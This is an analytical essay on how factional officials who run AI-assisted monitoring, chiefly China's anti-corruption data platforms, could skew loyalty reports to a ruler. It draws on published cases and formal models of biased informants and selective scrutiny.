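# How factions could use AI monitoring to mislead a ruler about who is loyal

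## How a ruler learns who is loyal, and where AI comes in

Authoritarian rulers govern through people they need but cannot fully trust. The ruler is the person at the top of an authoritarian state who can remove other senior figures. Those figures, the elite, are the generals, ministers, party secretaries and security chiefs whose support he needs. They can remove him if enough of them act together. In October 1964, colleagues whom Nikita Khrushchev had promoted removed him as leader of the Soviet Union. The plotters included the head of the KGB, the security service that should have warned him.

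A ruler can't easily tell who is loyal. A minister who is plotting applauds the ruler's speech as loudly as one who isn't, since silence would be dangerous for both. The ruler also can't follow his generals home or read through all their files himself. He therefore depends on operators, the officials who run the systems that monitor the elite or who report on it to him. Operators include secret-police chiefs, party inspectors, engineers who maintain databases of officials, and aides who summarize long files in a page.

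Operators have their own patrons and enemies. A faction is a group within the elite whose members promote and protect one another and compete with other groups. An operator who belongs to one will be reporting on some of its rivals. He may also be a suspect himself. 中央纪委国家监委 (2026), the joint office of China's party and state anti-corruption commissions, reported that inspectorates across the country opened cases against 1,685 of their own staff in the first half of 2026 and punished 1,535, including 59 officials of bureau rank.

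A purge is the removal of members of the elite by dismissal, arrest or killing. A ruler might purge loyal people because an operator from a rival faction manipulated the information he saw. Courtiers have long tried to mislead rulers this way. AI matters here because software now does part of the watching, sorting and summarising that clerks and informers used to do, and whoever runs the software has considerable influence over its output.

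### Five steps from a name to a decision

A report on someone's loyalty reaches the ruler in five steps, and an operator can interfere at every one.

1. Someone chooses whom to watch. An operator can aim the search at a rival's people and leave his own alone.
2. Clerks, informers and machines gather records: bank transfers, phone logs, travel, tender documents, denunciations. An operator can plant a false record or lose a true one.
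3. An analyst or a program turns the records into a flag or a loyalty score, which is a number or label for how likely a person is to be disloyal. An operator can pick signs of disloyalty that fit the rival faction and spare his own.
4. Someone writes a summary, because the ruler will read a page and not a file. An operator can drop the innocent explanation, or drop a friend's name.
5. The ruler believes the summary and acts on it. An operator can time the report for a moment of alarm, or keep away the people who would contradict it.

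In a small regime, a single security chief might control the first four of these steps, which is bad for the ruler. In a large one, several agencies usually share them, and each sees only part of the process. AI could make the ruler's position better or worse. A platform that combines many agencies' records lets a few people do what once took many, but it may also log who searched for what.

### What China's inspectors use

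China is the best-documented example, largely because the party publicises it. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the published figures come from the inspectors themselves or from state media repeating them, and inspectors have little reason to publicise their false alarms.

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Communist Party's internal watchdog, is at the centre of this system. Its public role is to investigate corruption, but officials can be accused of corruption and disloyalty together. Stefanie Kam, writing in March 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points to a former justice minister, a former agriculture minister and a former national sports chief who were all accused of political disloyalty as well as corruption. So a tool that detects corruption can also provide grounds for removing someone the ruler, or an operator,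 distrusts for other reasons.

The CCDI's fifth plenary session, in January 2026, put this technology among the year's priorities. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, reported for China Daily that the communiqué called for a digital system of discipline inspection and for lawful, regulated use of the tools, and that Xi Jinping told the session inspectors needed new methods to detect corruption promptly. The previous year's communiqué had already promoted big data. The explicit call to apply AI to public tendering was new in 2026, according to *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). By July, inspectors at the customs service had a module ready with 65 screening models covering 25 points before, during and after a tender.

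Liu Yi, one of the scholars Yang interviewed, wants platforms that combine data from many departments and analyse capital flows, shareholdings and kinship ties to expose shadow companies. But whoever runs such a platform can also use its data on kinship and shared ownership to map much of a faction.

The fullest published results come from Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai. It launched a system for supervising local officials in 2021 and, with the CCDI's guidance, extended it the next year to 40 fields of government, including procurement. The system connects 153 other systems, holds 6.4 billion records of officials using their powers, and runs more than 2,900 models on those records. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, 73% of which were verified. Inspectors turned 59,000 items into leads for investigation and recovered 1.409 billion yuan. *用AI查贪官*, a commentary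 by 马江博说趋势 (2026), reports these figures and credits the results to the discipline commission's own newspaper.

Most of the "models" that run there are simpler than the word suggests. Xiong writes in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, an admiring blog essay, that the builders went through more than 1,000 past corruption cases, sorted them into nine kinds of industry malpractice and seven kinds of corruption, and turned the patterns into tests for the data. Lin Jinteng, an official of the Zhejiang inspectorate, compares each model to a layer of filter paper that the data passes through, with a warning set off by whatever catches. Some of the tests are very simple. In Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, a warning goes off when the rent on a collectively owned property is 30% below its average for the previous three years, according to 赵 and 宋 (2026), in *一张“全国卷” 同答清廉题*.

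The discipline apparatus both runs the system and publishes the 73% figure, and nobody outside has checked it. If the figure applies to all the alerts, about 145,000 were "verified" and about 53,000 were not. But only 59,000 became leads, which suggests that most of the verified alerts concerned irregularities too small to pursue. The money involved also suggests this, since it averages less than 24,000 yuan per lead. Because the builders worked from past cases, the system is best at finding what inspectors had already learned to look for. If factional choices influenced those earlier investigations, some of that influence may remain in the rules.

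Some academics also doubt the tools in general. 王 and 李 (2026), in *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径*, argue that the technology is often detached from inspectors' real work, and that friction between digital rules and the way organisations run worsens the barriers between departments.

### One rigged tender

Officials like to tell the story of Feng Jiang, who headed the financing and construction section of a state asset office in Jiangshan, a county-level city in Zhejiang. Twenty-six companies had once bid to install lighting in the city's urban area. Years later, local inspectors ran the tender through their system. The winner's qualifications and technical terms were unremarkable, yet the reviewers had given it marks far above average, and the software issued warnings of unfair experts and bid-rigging.

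In *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, the business reporter 吕 (2026) writes that investigators went on to establish that the winner's owner had lobbied the person in charge of the tender through Feng, and had paid 500,000 yuan for it. They then used the system to recheck other projects involving Feng and his fellow suspects, and found more. NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*, which draws on a documentary by the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the inspectors had detained Feng in January 2025 and that a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison that November. A local inspector, Wang Rongfei, told CCTV that his office had too many tenders to check them all, and that the data gave it leads to follow.

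The software did much of the first and third of the five steps and found an odd score. Human investigators then went back to the second step to look for evidence that would stand up, and found the bribe. This division of labour protects an innocent person only as long as the investigators are willing to drop a lead. If they want a result, searching everything a busy official has ever signed will often turn up something.

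Once old tender files are digitized, inspectors can recheck them whenever they have a new rule or a new suspect, and they have begun to do this on a large scale. 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), from the Phoenix news site, reports that at least four provincial-level regions (Anhui, Shanghai, Sichuan and Jiangxi) have been rechecking old projects in 2026. According to 吕, Shanghai's platform has gone through 12,000 past projects since the end of May. Whoever controls such an archive can choose when to search a particular person's past.

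### Language models, so far mostly assistants

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, play a smaller part in this than headlines about "AI anti-corruption" suggest. The best-known example involves DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. In March 2025, inspectors in Suihua, a city in the north-east, used DeepSeek to search welfare data and found dead people still receiving subsidies. Kam's article for RSIS reports three of them, while Xiong reports eleven suspicious cases. Both also say that DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network with 20 shell companies, which Xiong places in Zhengzhou, and that the same work would have taken three months by hand. Neither account names a defendant or a court, so the speed-up is only a claim for now.

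The commentator 马江博说趋势 writes that in everyday use, language models mostly guide inspectors, alert them to problems and help with documents, while most detection still relies on rules written by people. In June 2026 the CCDI said that it would build a language model for discipline inspection "steadily and prudently". The systems are local. Zhejiang has one for the whole province, and Wuhan has built one that covers only housing repair funds. They share models and rules, but no national platform for handling cases connects them. This limits how a faction could use them, because no single operator, as far as the public knows, can score the whole Chinese elite.

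Chinese writers are fairly frank about the danger of trusting an AI alert. 吕 warns that models can hallucinate, or confidently produce false statements, that skewed data can set off false alarms, and that an investigator who treats an alert as fact may let it shape how they read the rest of the case. 吕 proposes recording why each alert arose, which data went into it and how the system calculated it, so that a person can check it. An operator acting in bad faith would prefer not to have such a record.

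### How high the documented cases reach

Most of the officials these systems have caught are minor, though a small alert can lead to a large case. In Ningbo, an alert exposed a village official who drew a public subsidy while claiming some 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. In Dazhu, a county in Sichuan whose platform links the data of 22 departments, a model for land clearances flagged a village official who had obtained five resettlement flats and 1.7 million yuan by inventing houses and inflating floor areas. That inquiry led to the land acquisition centre of Dazhou, the city that governs the county. 赵 and 宋 report that it involved more than 60 people and recovered more than 230 million yuan.

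A few cases involve more senior officials. 凤凰网 describes a group of cases that officials credit to a combination of AI, big data and blockchain analysis. These cases range from clerks in public institutions to officials of full bureau rank, the level of a director who runs one department inside a ministry. Its most senior example is Yao Qian, who ran the technology department of the securities regulator and took 2,000 ether, a cryptocurrency. Yang adds Li Yong, the former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, whom a court sentenced to 14 years in August 2025. Investigators analysed decades of Li's work records and compared them with business relationships, project documents and personal connections. China Daily calls this data analysis and does not mention AI.

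Above that level there is less evidence. Liang and Dang report in *China's anti-corruption watchdog reveals how former banker fell in bribery scandal* that the anti-corruption campaign caught a record 65 high-ranking officials in 2025. The campaign has also brought down former defence ministers, but no known public account shows an AI system picking out a minister or a general. It is a reasonable supposition, but only a supposition, that a method that works on a section head's tenders would work on a minister's, and that somebody has tried it.

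There is also no publicly known case, in China or elsewhere, of an AI report on loyalty deceiving a national leader. It is unclear how much weight this absence deserves, because the tools are new, the files are secret, and a successful deception would look like an ordinary purge to outsiders.

### From corruption to loyalty

Loyalty is harder to measure than a rigged tender, which leaves a contract and a set of scores behind. The nearest thing to an official attempt is a city system described in *科技赋能政治监督* (August 2026), an article in the discipline commission's newspaper, 中国纪检监察报. The system takes in some 57,000 items of more than 90 types from 27 offices. It uses them to monitor the "political ecology" of the Party committees under the city, the party's term for the health of political life inside an organisation. The software generates an index, draws up "portraits" of the most serious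 problems and sends warnings graded by risk. It rates committees, not individuals, though a bad index is unlikely to help a committee's secretary. The 57,000 items are so few compared with Zhejiang's 6.4 billion that officials could have compiled many of them by hand.

Records on individual officials are also going into databases. In the north-western province of Gansu, the Party's organisation department, which handles appointments, has turned the CVs of all officials from deputy-division rank upwards into searchable data, according to 中国新闻周刊's *1200卷干部档案，有200多条问题* (2026). The stated purpose is to help choose whom to promote, and the description doesn't mention loyalty scores. But such a database can show who served under whom and for how long, which is one of the usual ways outsiders work out who belongs to which faction.

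The one notorious attempt to read loyalty from a person's body dates from July 2022, when an AI institute in Hefei, in Anhui province, publicised equipment that read Party members' facial expressions and brain waves while they studied political material, to judge how well they were taking it in. The institute removed the post after an online outcry. Even if the equipment worked, it measured attention rather than loyalty, and a conspirator has good reason to pay attention. Individuals can also be scored with much simpler tools. Turkey used a spreadsheet, the FETÖ-Meter, to rate military officers for ties to a banned movement.

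Some people in China want to build politics further into the software. Gong, a researcher at a digital supervision laboratory in Chengdu, argues in *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization* that the political requirements of strict Party governance should be "deeply embedded in the algorithmic rules" for screening data, building models and issuing early warnings. Gong also wants to pool data on finance, approvals, public resources and personnel, and to build models that detect deviations in behaviour as well as unusual flows of money. The piece, published in the party-run Guangming Daily on 3 June 2026, is one academic's essay and not a regulation, but it shows what a specialist can acceptably propose in a national newspaper.

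The proposal would make different kinds of mistakes and tricks possible. A warning about a low rent can be checked against the lease. A warning that an official was slow to carry out a central directive is harder to check, because someone has to decide which directives count and how slow is too slow. A model that flags such delays would also treat an official who delayed because the order was unworkable the same as one who meant to sabotage it. An operator could set the terms to target a particular group of officials without introducing any errors into the model's calculations.

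Gong recognizes at least part of the problem. In the same essay, he calls for algorithmic audits (checks on how the models reach their results) and clear responsibilities at each stage to guard against biased algorithms and the abuse of power. He does not say who would carry out the audits. If the discipline inspectorates did, they would be auditing systems they operate themselves.

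## Why the people who report on loyalty have reason to distort

An inspectorate that audits its own software is mainly a worry if its officials can gain from a wrong answer. Economists and political scientists have studied when officials can gain this way, mostly with secret-police chiefs in mind. They use formal models, which are simplified imaginary situations where two or three players each have certain goals and information, and they calculate what each player would do. This lets them work out when a selfish security chief would tell the truth, though not how often real chiefs lie. The conditions for truth-telling are stricter than a ruler might hope.

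### The clever vizier

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) uses "vizier", the title of a Muslim monarch's chief minister, for any close subordinate who guards a dictator against plots and could also join one. These viziers differ in competence, meaning how well they can tell a plotter who will probably win from one who will probably lose. A ruler wants a guard with this ability, but a traitor also needs it to decide which plot to join.

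Some made-up numbers show the problem. (This is a stripped-down version of the argument, not the paper's own equations.) Suppose half of all plotters are strong and would succeed nine times in ten with the vizier's help, while the other half are weak and would succeed one time in ten. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains 10 units of whatever he values. If the plot fails he loses 10, because the ruler survives and punishes him. Staying loyal is worth 2. So he gains from treason when

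10p − 10(1 − p) > 2,

where p is the plot's chance of success as far as he can tell.

A dull vizier can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he always puts p, the plot's chance of success, at 0.5. Treason is then worth nothing to him on average, and he stays loyal. A sharp vizier sees that p is 0.9 when a strong plotter approaches him, which makes treason worth 8, so he changes sides. When a weak plotter approaches, treason is worth −8, so he reports the plotter. A ruler who hires the sharp vizier gets someone who is better at detecting plots but will betray him to the more dangerous half of his enemies.

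Punishing treason harder does little to prevent it. A ruler can only punish a traitor if he is still in power afterwards, so the threat is weakest against the plots most likely to succeed. If he doubles the penalty from 10 to 20, the sharp vizier's gain from joining a strong plotter drops only from 8 to 7. Deterring him would take a penalty of 70, and if the original penalty was execution, it is hard to see how the ruler could make it seven times worse. Rewards have the same defect, because the ruler must stay in power to deliver them. If he has an even chance of lasting the year, a promise of 2 units for staying loyal is worth only 1 to the vizier.

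This is why Egorov and Sonin expect weak rulers in particular to pick mediocre but loyal subordinates. Suppose a ruler is so secure that even a strong plotter would succeed only four times in ten. Treason is then worth −2 to the sharp vizier, so he stays loyal, and the ruler can use his talents without the risk of betrayal that a weak ruler would face.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Still, the model implies a problem with judging a security chief by results. The sharp vizier hands over every weak plotter he meets, so his record of exposed conspiracies is long and genuine, but it gives the ruler almost no evidence of what he will do when he meets a strong one.

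AI monitoring also weakens the ruler's usual remedy, which is to hire a mediocre vizier who can't work out which conspiracy will win. If that vizier runs a system that maps which generals meet each other, he may be able to see in its output what he would have missed on his own. Egorov and Sonin did not have such a system in mind, and nobody has shown that one can forecast coups. But competence in their model is simply information, which can come from the vizier's software as well as from his own judgement.

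### Who joined Argentina's secret police

Data on the quality of secret policemen are rare, but Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel found some in Argentina. The army dominated politics there in the 1970s, and a junta, a committee of military commanders, took power in 1976. Intelligence Battalion 601 was the centre of the secret police. All the conventional intelligence agencies and regular army units had to pass what they knew to the battalion, whose agents processed it and sent it up to the junta or back down the chain of command. The battalion also kidnapped people, and most of those it took to its secret detention centres died there after torture.

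*Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel, 2019) could compare officers who joined the battalion with those who didn't, because the battalion drew its officers from the ordinary army. Scharpf and Gläßel combined a list of the battalion's members, published by Argentina's justice ministry, with career records from more than 20 archives. Their data covered all 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, including 152 who served in the battalion. They tested whether where an officer had finished in his class predicted whether he joined, accounting for his branch of the army, his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate of his home province and the kind of training he had received.

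Class rank did predict who served in the battalion. An average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in it if he graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated bottom. The uncertainty is fairly wide (2% to 4% at the top, 5% to 14% at the bottom), but the ranges don't overlap. The bottom graduate was 3.6 times as likely to serve, which Scharpf and Gläßel less accurately call a 360% increase. Rank was still a poor guide to individuals, since about nine in ten of the worst graduates never joined.

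Their explanation starts with the officers' ambitions. The Argentine army had an "up-or-out" system, in which officers who were passed over for promotion too often had to retire. Officers with poor grades were less likely to get the advanced training that led to senior posts, and more likely to retire early. Secret-police work was unpleasant enough that better-placed colleagues had little reason to compete for it. Officers could ask to serve in the battalion, but the general staff decided who did, and postings lasted almost three years on average. During their service, many of the battalion's agents got into the Higher War School for advanced training that their grades would normally have denied them.

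This fits Egorov and Sonin's prediction, but it doesn't confirm their reason for it. The battalion could have filled up with poor students even if no general feared a clever subordinate. Scharpf and Gläßel had data on grades and careers, but none on whether poor students were more loyal. They also cite McMahon and Slantchev (2015), who directly challenge the theory. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler always has an incentive to hire skilled guardians and limit their resources, and would hire an incompetent one only if he mistook him for competent. Scharpf and Gläßel note that both sides concede that parts of their theories are barely measurable, so nobody has tested them systematically. The Argentine study doesn't settle the dispute either, since most of the men in it were junior officers, not viziers.

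An officer who joins the secret police to rescue his career has a motive to distort that has nothing to do with factions. He has to show zeal, and the easiest way is to find enemies. Scharpf and Gläßel cite a Uruguayan officer who said that the authorities rewarded repressive zeal with promotions and assignments. The data can't show whether the battalion's weaker graduates accused more innocent people than their better-qualified colleagues did. But a ruler who fills his monitoring service with such men should expect them to report too many threats rather than too few.

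### Agents who can't resign

Egorov and Sonin assume that the ruler has a vizier and that someone other than the vizier starts the plot. Scott Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer theory, by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, that drops both assumptions. They ask whether the ruler would recruit a right-hand man when that man is himself the threat. The game continues after a coup, with the agent who seized power becoming the new ruler and having to decide whom he can trust.

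They call the theory relational, a term from the economics of organisations for agreements that no court enforces and that last only while both sides prefer to continue. A company's managers and staff can turn to the courts when an informal understanding breaks down, but a dictator has nobody above him who can guarantee that he remains the boss. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in an earlier version of the work, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, that his agent may have no safe way to leave either. The dictator might treat a resignation as a betrayal and respond with prison or death, so a coup may be the agent's only real alternative to staying.

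That matters for reporting. An ordinary employee who has lost his boss's confidence can look for another job. A security chief in the same position has to keep the ruler's confidence or remove the ruler, and he can work towards either by shaping what the ruler hears. Someone with no plan to seize power may still exaggerate the threat from a rival because the rival might replace him. (This is an inference from their set-up. Reports play no part in what they have published of the theory so far.)

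The calculations yield three kinds of regime, and the theorists give a historical example of each. Some rulers govern alone, as Idi Amin did for much of his eight years in Uganda, when he often served as his own defence minister. This is most likely when the ruler is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power, or when power is so lucrative that any deputy would want it. Most rulers recruit a deputy of middling ability, who is useful without being too dangerous, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very able rulers can risk appointing very able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey.

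At *Models of Autocracy*, an American Economic Association conference session in January 2026, Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja added a reason why talent is so threatening. An able agent is more likely to win a coup, and he also has more to gain from one because he would be better at preventing the next. The historical examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and one could probably find a dictator who doesn't fit for each type.

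A ruler who governs without a security chief would seem to have the most to gain from AI monitoring, since it offers some of the benefits of having one, but he still needs someone to connect the databases, decide what counts as a warning and repair the system when it breaks. If he can't do this himself, whoever does it becomes in effect his vizier, and the ruler may not recognise that person's importance because their title is chief engineer.

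### When a biased operator tells the truth

Even if the informant a ruler hires has no interest in a coup, he may report dishonestly on people he dislikes.

Stalin's secret-police chief, Nikolai Yezhov, compiled lists of political enemies and met with him eighty-nine times between 30 January and 17 November 1938, about once every three days. Hübert and Little (2021) take these figures from the historian Paul Gregory and use the relationship to introduce a model of reporting in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*. Kompromat is compromising material, which a leader can hold over a subordinate to keep him honest. Before adding kompromat to the model, they work out how a biased agent behaves when nobody threatens him. This is a "cheap talk" model, meaning that the agent can report anything without direct penalty and his report proves nothing.

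The model has a leader and the head of his secret police, called the ruler and the operator here. A person or group under suspicion poses a level of danger between 0 and 1. The operator receives a low or high signal that the ruler doesn't see. A reasonable observer would estimate the danger at, say, 0.2 after a low signal and 0.8 after a high one. The gap between the two estimates is C, which is 0.6 in this example. Hübert and Little treat C as a measure of how good the secret police are at gathering information. C is small if they rely on a few unreliable informants, because a report of a plot then barely changes the estimate, and large if they have a network of well-placed professionals.

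The operator then tells the ruler "low" or "high", truthfully or not, and the ruler decides how harshly to act. The ruler wants harshness to match the danger, while the operator wants it to match the danger plus an extra amount, b, his bias. Each man's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the harshness he wants and the harshness the ruler chooses, so the operator will send whichever report brings the ruler's choice closest to what the operator wants.

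The person reporting wants the ruler to be harsh. After a high signal he has no reason to lie, because an honest report already leads to the harsher of the two responses. He is tempted to lie after a low signal because, if the ruler believes the report, a false alarm leads the ruler to act at 0.8 instead of 0.2.

- If the operator's bias is 0.2, he would like the ruler to act at 0.4. The truth misses by 0.2 and the lie by 0.4, so he tells the truth.
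- If his bias is 0.4, he would like 0.6. The truth misses by 0.4 and the lie by only 0.2, so he reports a danger that isn't there.

In general the truth misses by b and the lie by C − b. The operator is honest when

b² ≤ (C − b)², which simplifies to b ≤ C/2.

With C at 0.6 the limit is 0.3, and the two operators fall on either side of it.

If a better monitoring system moves the estimates apart to 0.05 and 0.95, C rises to 0.9 and the limit to 0.45. The operator with a bias of 0.4 now wants the ruler to act at 0.45 after a low signal. The ruler takes reports of danger more seriously than before, so a lie would make him act at 0.95, which is 0.5 more than the operator wants. The truth would make him act at 0.05, which is only 0.4 less. The operator therefore reports honestly, even though nobody has audited him, threatened him or changed his mind about his rival.

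This is the best theoretical case that AI monitoring helps a ruler. It does not depend on the operator's virtue, and it contradicts the common intuition that a more powerful surveillance system is more tempting to abuse.

When the operator's bias is over the limit, a ruler who knows about it expects to hear "high" whatever the signal was, so he ignores the reports. If the two signals are equally common, he treats everyone under suspicion as a 0.5, which is too harsh on the harmless and too lenient on the dangerous. The operator is worse off too. With a bias of 0.4 and estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, his average loss (the square of the mismatch) is 0.25 when the ruler ignores him, but would be 0.16 if he could commit to telling the truth. He would willingly promise to be honest, but the ruler has no reason to believe him.

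The false alarm therefore works best on a ruler who underestimates the operator's bias. If the ruler thinks the bias is 0.2 when it is 0.4, he will believe the operator and act at 0.8 against someone whose estimated danger is 0.2. Hübert and Little assume in this model that the leader knows his agent's bias. That assumption is optimistic for a factional regime, because members of a faction have strong reason to hide how much they want a rival gone.

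### Where better monitoring stops helping

The danger scale runs from 0 to 1, so two estimates can differ by at most 1, and an operator can have a bias of at most 0.5 and still report honestly. An operator with a bias of 0.6 will raise false alarms however good the technology becomes. Some factional motives also don't fit the way the model defines bias. The model's agent wants the ruler to be somewhat harsher, but he holds back from lying because the ruler might go too far. An official who wants a rival permanently removed doesn't have that reason to hold back, because he wouldn't consider any action against the rival too harsh.

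An operator also has different biases towards different people. He may want the ruler to be harsher towards a rival and gentler towards a protégé. Hübert and Little note that the same condition applies to leniency, so an operator whose wish for leniency is larger than C/2 will call a dangerous friend harmless. He probably has no feelings about most of the thousands of officials in his database, and he will report on them honestly. If the ruler checks a random sample of reports, he will find nearly all of them honest, because the dishonest ones concern the few people whose removal would change the balance between factions.

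Better monitoring may raise b as well as C, although the argument for it also assumes that b stays constant. A stronger system makes its operator more important, so he may see a chance at posts that were previously out of reach, with particular people standing in the way. An operator with a bias of 0.2, for example, is honest when the limit is 0.3. If a new system raises the limit to 0.45 but his new prospects raise his bias to 0.5, he becomes dishonest. For an operator at the limit, monitoring makes honesty more likely only if his bias grows less than half as fast as C. No study has measured how quickly ambition grows with access to data.

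It also matters that only the operator can read the signal. When his bias is over the limit and the ruler knows it, the ruler gains nothing from a better system. He acts on an estimate of 0.5 whether the operator's estimates are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.05 and 0.95. But the operator does learn more from the system the ruler paid for, and so becomes Egorov and Sonin's sharp vizier. A second person who could read the same signal would change this, and a competitor with a different source might too.

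Perhaps the worst case is a system that the ruler overrates. Hübert and Little don't consider this case, but their arithmetic easily extends to it. Suppose the ruler believes the system's estimates are 0.05 and 0.95, but the system is poor and the correct estimates are 0.4 and 0.6. The ruler knows that his operator has a bias of 0.2. He thinks the limit for truthful reporting is 0.45, so he concludes that the operator has no reason to lie. The limit is actually 0.1. After a low signal, the operator wants the ruler to act at 0.6. The ruler would act at 0.05 if told the truth and at 0.95 if lied to. Since 0.95 is closer to 0.6, the operator lies, and the ruler acts with almost full force against someone for whom the system gave a low signal.

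So a ruler gains from supposedly better monitoring only if it really is better and he has a fair idea of how much. That is hard to learn, because a ruler who removes a suspected plotter seldom finds out whether the plot existed, and the operator who raised the alarm is unlikely to tell him if it didn't.

### Politics, corruption and what each costs the ruler

An operator can also exploit his position in ways other than making false reports. Economists call it moral hazard when someone acts on another's behalf and can serve himself instead because his employer can't watch him closely enough. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, distinguish two types among the security agents who protect a ruler. In "politics", the agent uses his influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power. In "corruption", he makes money without reducing the ruler's income, for instance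 by extorting a businessman. They find that corruption is the greater danger to the ruler, contrary to what one would expect.

The ruler in their model starts with resources of 1. He gives the security agency (the agent) a budget B and keeps the rest as rents, the income and privileges of office. He also promises the agent a share s of those rents. The ruler is more likely to survive if the agent spends more of the budget on protection. If he falls, both get nothing. The agent can divert part of the budget to politics or corruption, and the ruler can't prevent this directly. He can only choose B and s so that the agent is no better off diverting money.

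If the agent spends the whole budget on protection, the ruler survives with probability B. Moving a tiny amount into politics lowers that probability and raises the agent's share, s, by the same amount. The agent's loss is proportional to s, which he now risks, and his gain is proportional to B, the chance that he lives to enjoy it. So he stays honest if s is at least as large as B. The ruler does best by setting both s and B at one third.

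Corruption is different because the money comes from outside the ruler's rents. Let γ (gamma) be what the agent earns from corruption per unit of diverted budget. The agent now stays honest only if s(1 − B) is at least γB. With γ at 1, the highest value the model allows, a ruler who kept the budget at one third would have to promise the agent half of the rents instead of a third. He does better to cut the budget to a quarter, so that there is less to steal. Dragu and Przeworski work out the results in their *Appendix for “Preventive Repression”*, and the table compares them.

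| | Politics only | Corruption also possible, at its most profitable (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Security budget | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Agent's share of rents | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ruler's chance of survival | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Ruler's expected payoff | 4/27 (about 0.148) | 1/8 (0.125) |
| Agent's expected payoff | 2/27 (about 0.074) | 1/16 (about 0.063) |

The agent in the right-hand column doesn't steal anything, because the ruler has made sure he has no reason to. Removing the temptation hurts the ruler by leaving him with a smaller and weaker security service. The agent would also be better off if the chance to steal had never existed. None of this happens when corruption pays badly. If γ is no more than two thirds, the agent earns at least as much from politics, and the ruler's chance of survival stays at one third.

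Corruption in an AI monitoring system could mean an operator taking money to delete an alert, warn a suspect, or run a search on somebody's business competitor. Using the system to bring down a rival faction and take its posts is closer to politics than to corruption. The cases that Chinese inspectorates open against their own staff suggest that temptation is fairly common in this work, though the published total doesn't show how many involved the data systems. If a search platform makes corrupt favours quicker to provide and easier to price, it raises γ, and the ruler may respond by keeping the platform smaller than he would like.

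Factional intrigue can harm a ruler more than Dragu and Przeworski's model allows for. In their model, politics means that the agent takes a larger share of the spoils. It does not include persuading the ruler to arrest a loyal general, which would also weaken the ruler's protection. The model leaves out treason too, because it assumes that an agent gets nothing when the ruler falls and so would never help overthrow him. Khrushchev's KGB chief helped overthrow him, and plainly expected to get more than nothing. Politics and corruption can also occur together. If a faction pays an operator for a false report on its rival, the faction is engaging in politics and the operator in corruption.

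*Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows that a large security budget can be a sign of weakness. In its model, as corruption and similar problems grow inside the security services, higher spending goes with a lower capacity for repression. In the 2018 model, by contrast, the budget and the ruler's protection fall together, so an observer could judge one from the other. Researchers often measure the strength of a security apparatus by its spending or staff numbers, and so may mistake a weak one for a strong one. A ruler could make the same mistake if he judges his monitoring by the number of models it runs or the billions of records it holds.

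## Choosing whom to watch

The operator in Hübert and Little's model misleads the ruler by misreporting what he has found, but an operator who chooses whom to search doesn't need to lie. He can search his rivals thoroughly, leave his friends alone and report every result truthfully. This is selective scrutiny, which means searching one group harder than another so that more wrongdoing turns up in the first. It may be the safest way to mislead a ruler, because every file the operator hands over would pass an audit.

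### Equal guilt, unequal files

Suppose two factions have 100 members each, and 60 in each have done something punishable, such as taking a bribe. A search of a guilty person finds the offence 80% of the time, and a search of an innocent person finds nothing. The operator belongs to one faction and searches 10% of its members and 90% of the other's, picking people without knowing who is guilty.

| | Operator's faction | Rival faction |
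|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 100 |
| Guilty members | 60 | 60 |
| Members searched | 10 | 90 |
| Guilty members among those searched | 6 | 54 |
| Cases that reach the ruler | about 5 | about 43 |

A ruler who sees only the last row will think the rival faction is about nine times as corrupt as the operator's. If he dismisses everyone in the files, he punishes no innocent people, but he strengthens the operator's faction, which is now the more corrupt of the two. It has 95 members left, 55 of them guilty, while the rival faction has 57 left, 17 of them guilty.

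Better technology makes this worse. If a search found every offence instead of 80% of them, the ruler would receive 6 cases and 54, a gap of 48 instead of 38. This operator already reports honestly on everything he finds, so Hübert and Little's argument that better monitoring can make a biased operator honest does not help here.

The ruler could detect the trick by asking how many people the operator searched. Five cases from 10 searches is a rate of 50%, and 43 from 90 is about 48%, which suggests that the factions are about equally guilty. But if the operator knows which of his friends are innocent, he can search only those 40 and truthfully report 40 searches and no cases.

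He can also search both factions equally often but with tools that work better on his rivals. Suppose he searches 90 people on each side, but has connected the databases that would expose his rivals and neglected those that would expose his friends. A search now catches 80% of guilty rivals and 20% of guilty friends. The ruler gets 43 cases against the rivals and 11 against the friends. When he checks that both sides were searched equally often, he finds that they were, which makes him more likely to believe the false conclusion that the rivals are less loyal.

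### Where software settles who gets searched

In a paper-based inspectorate, an official can protect a friend by not sending anyone to inspect him. An automated system spreads the choice of whom to inspect across many settings, most of which look like technical details. In *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, David Cowhig (2026) introduces a translated Chinese essay and remarks that the results of such automation depend on who holds the data and how they define suspicious behaviour.

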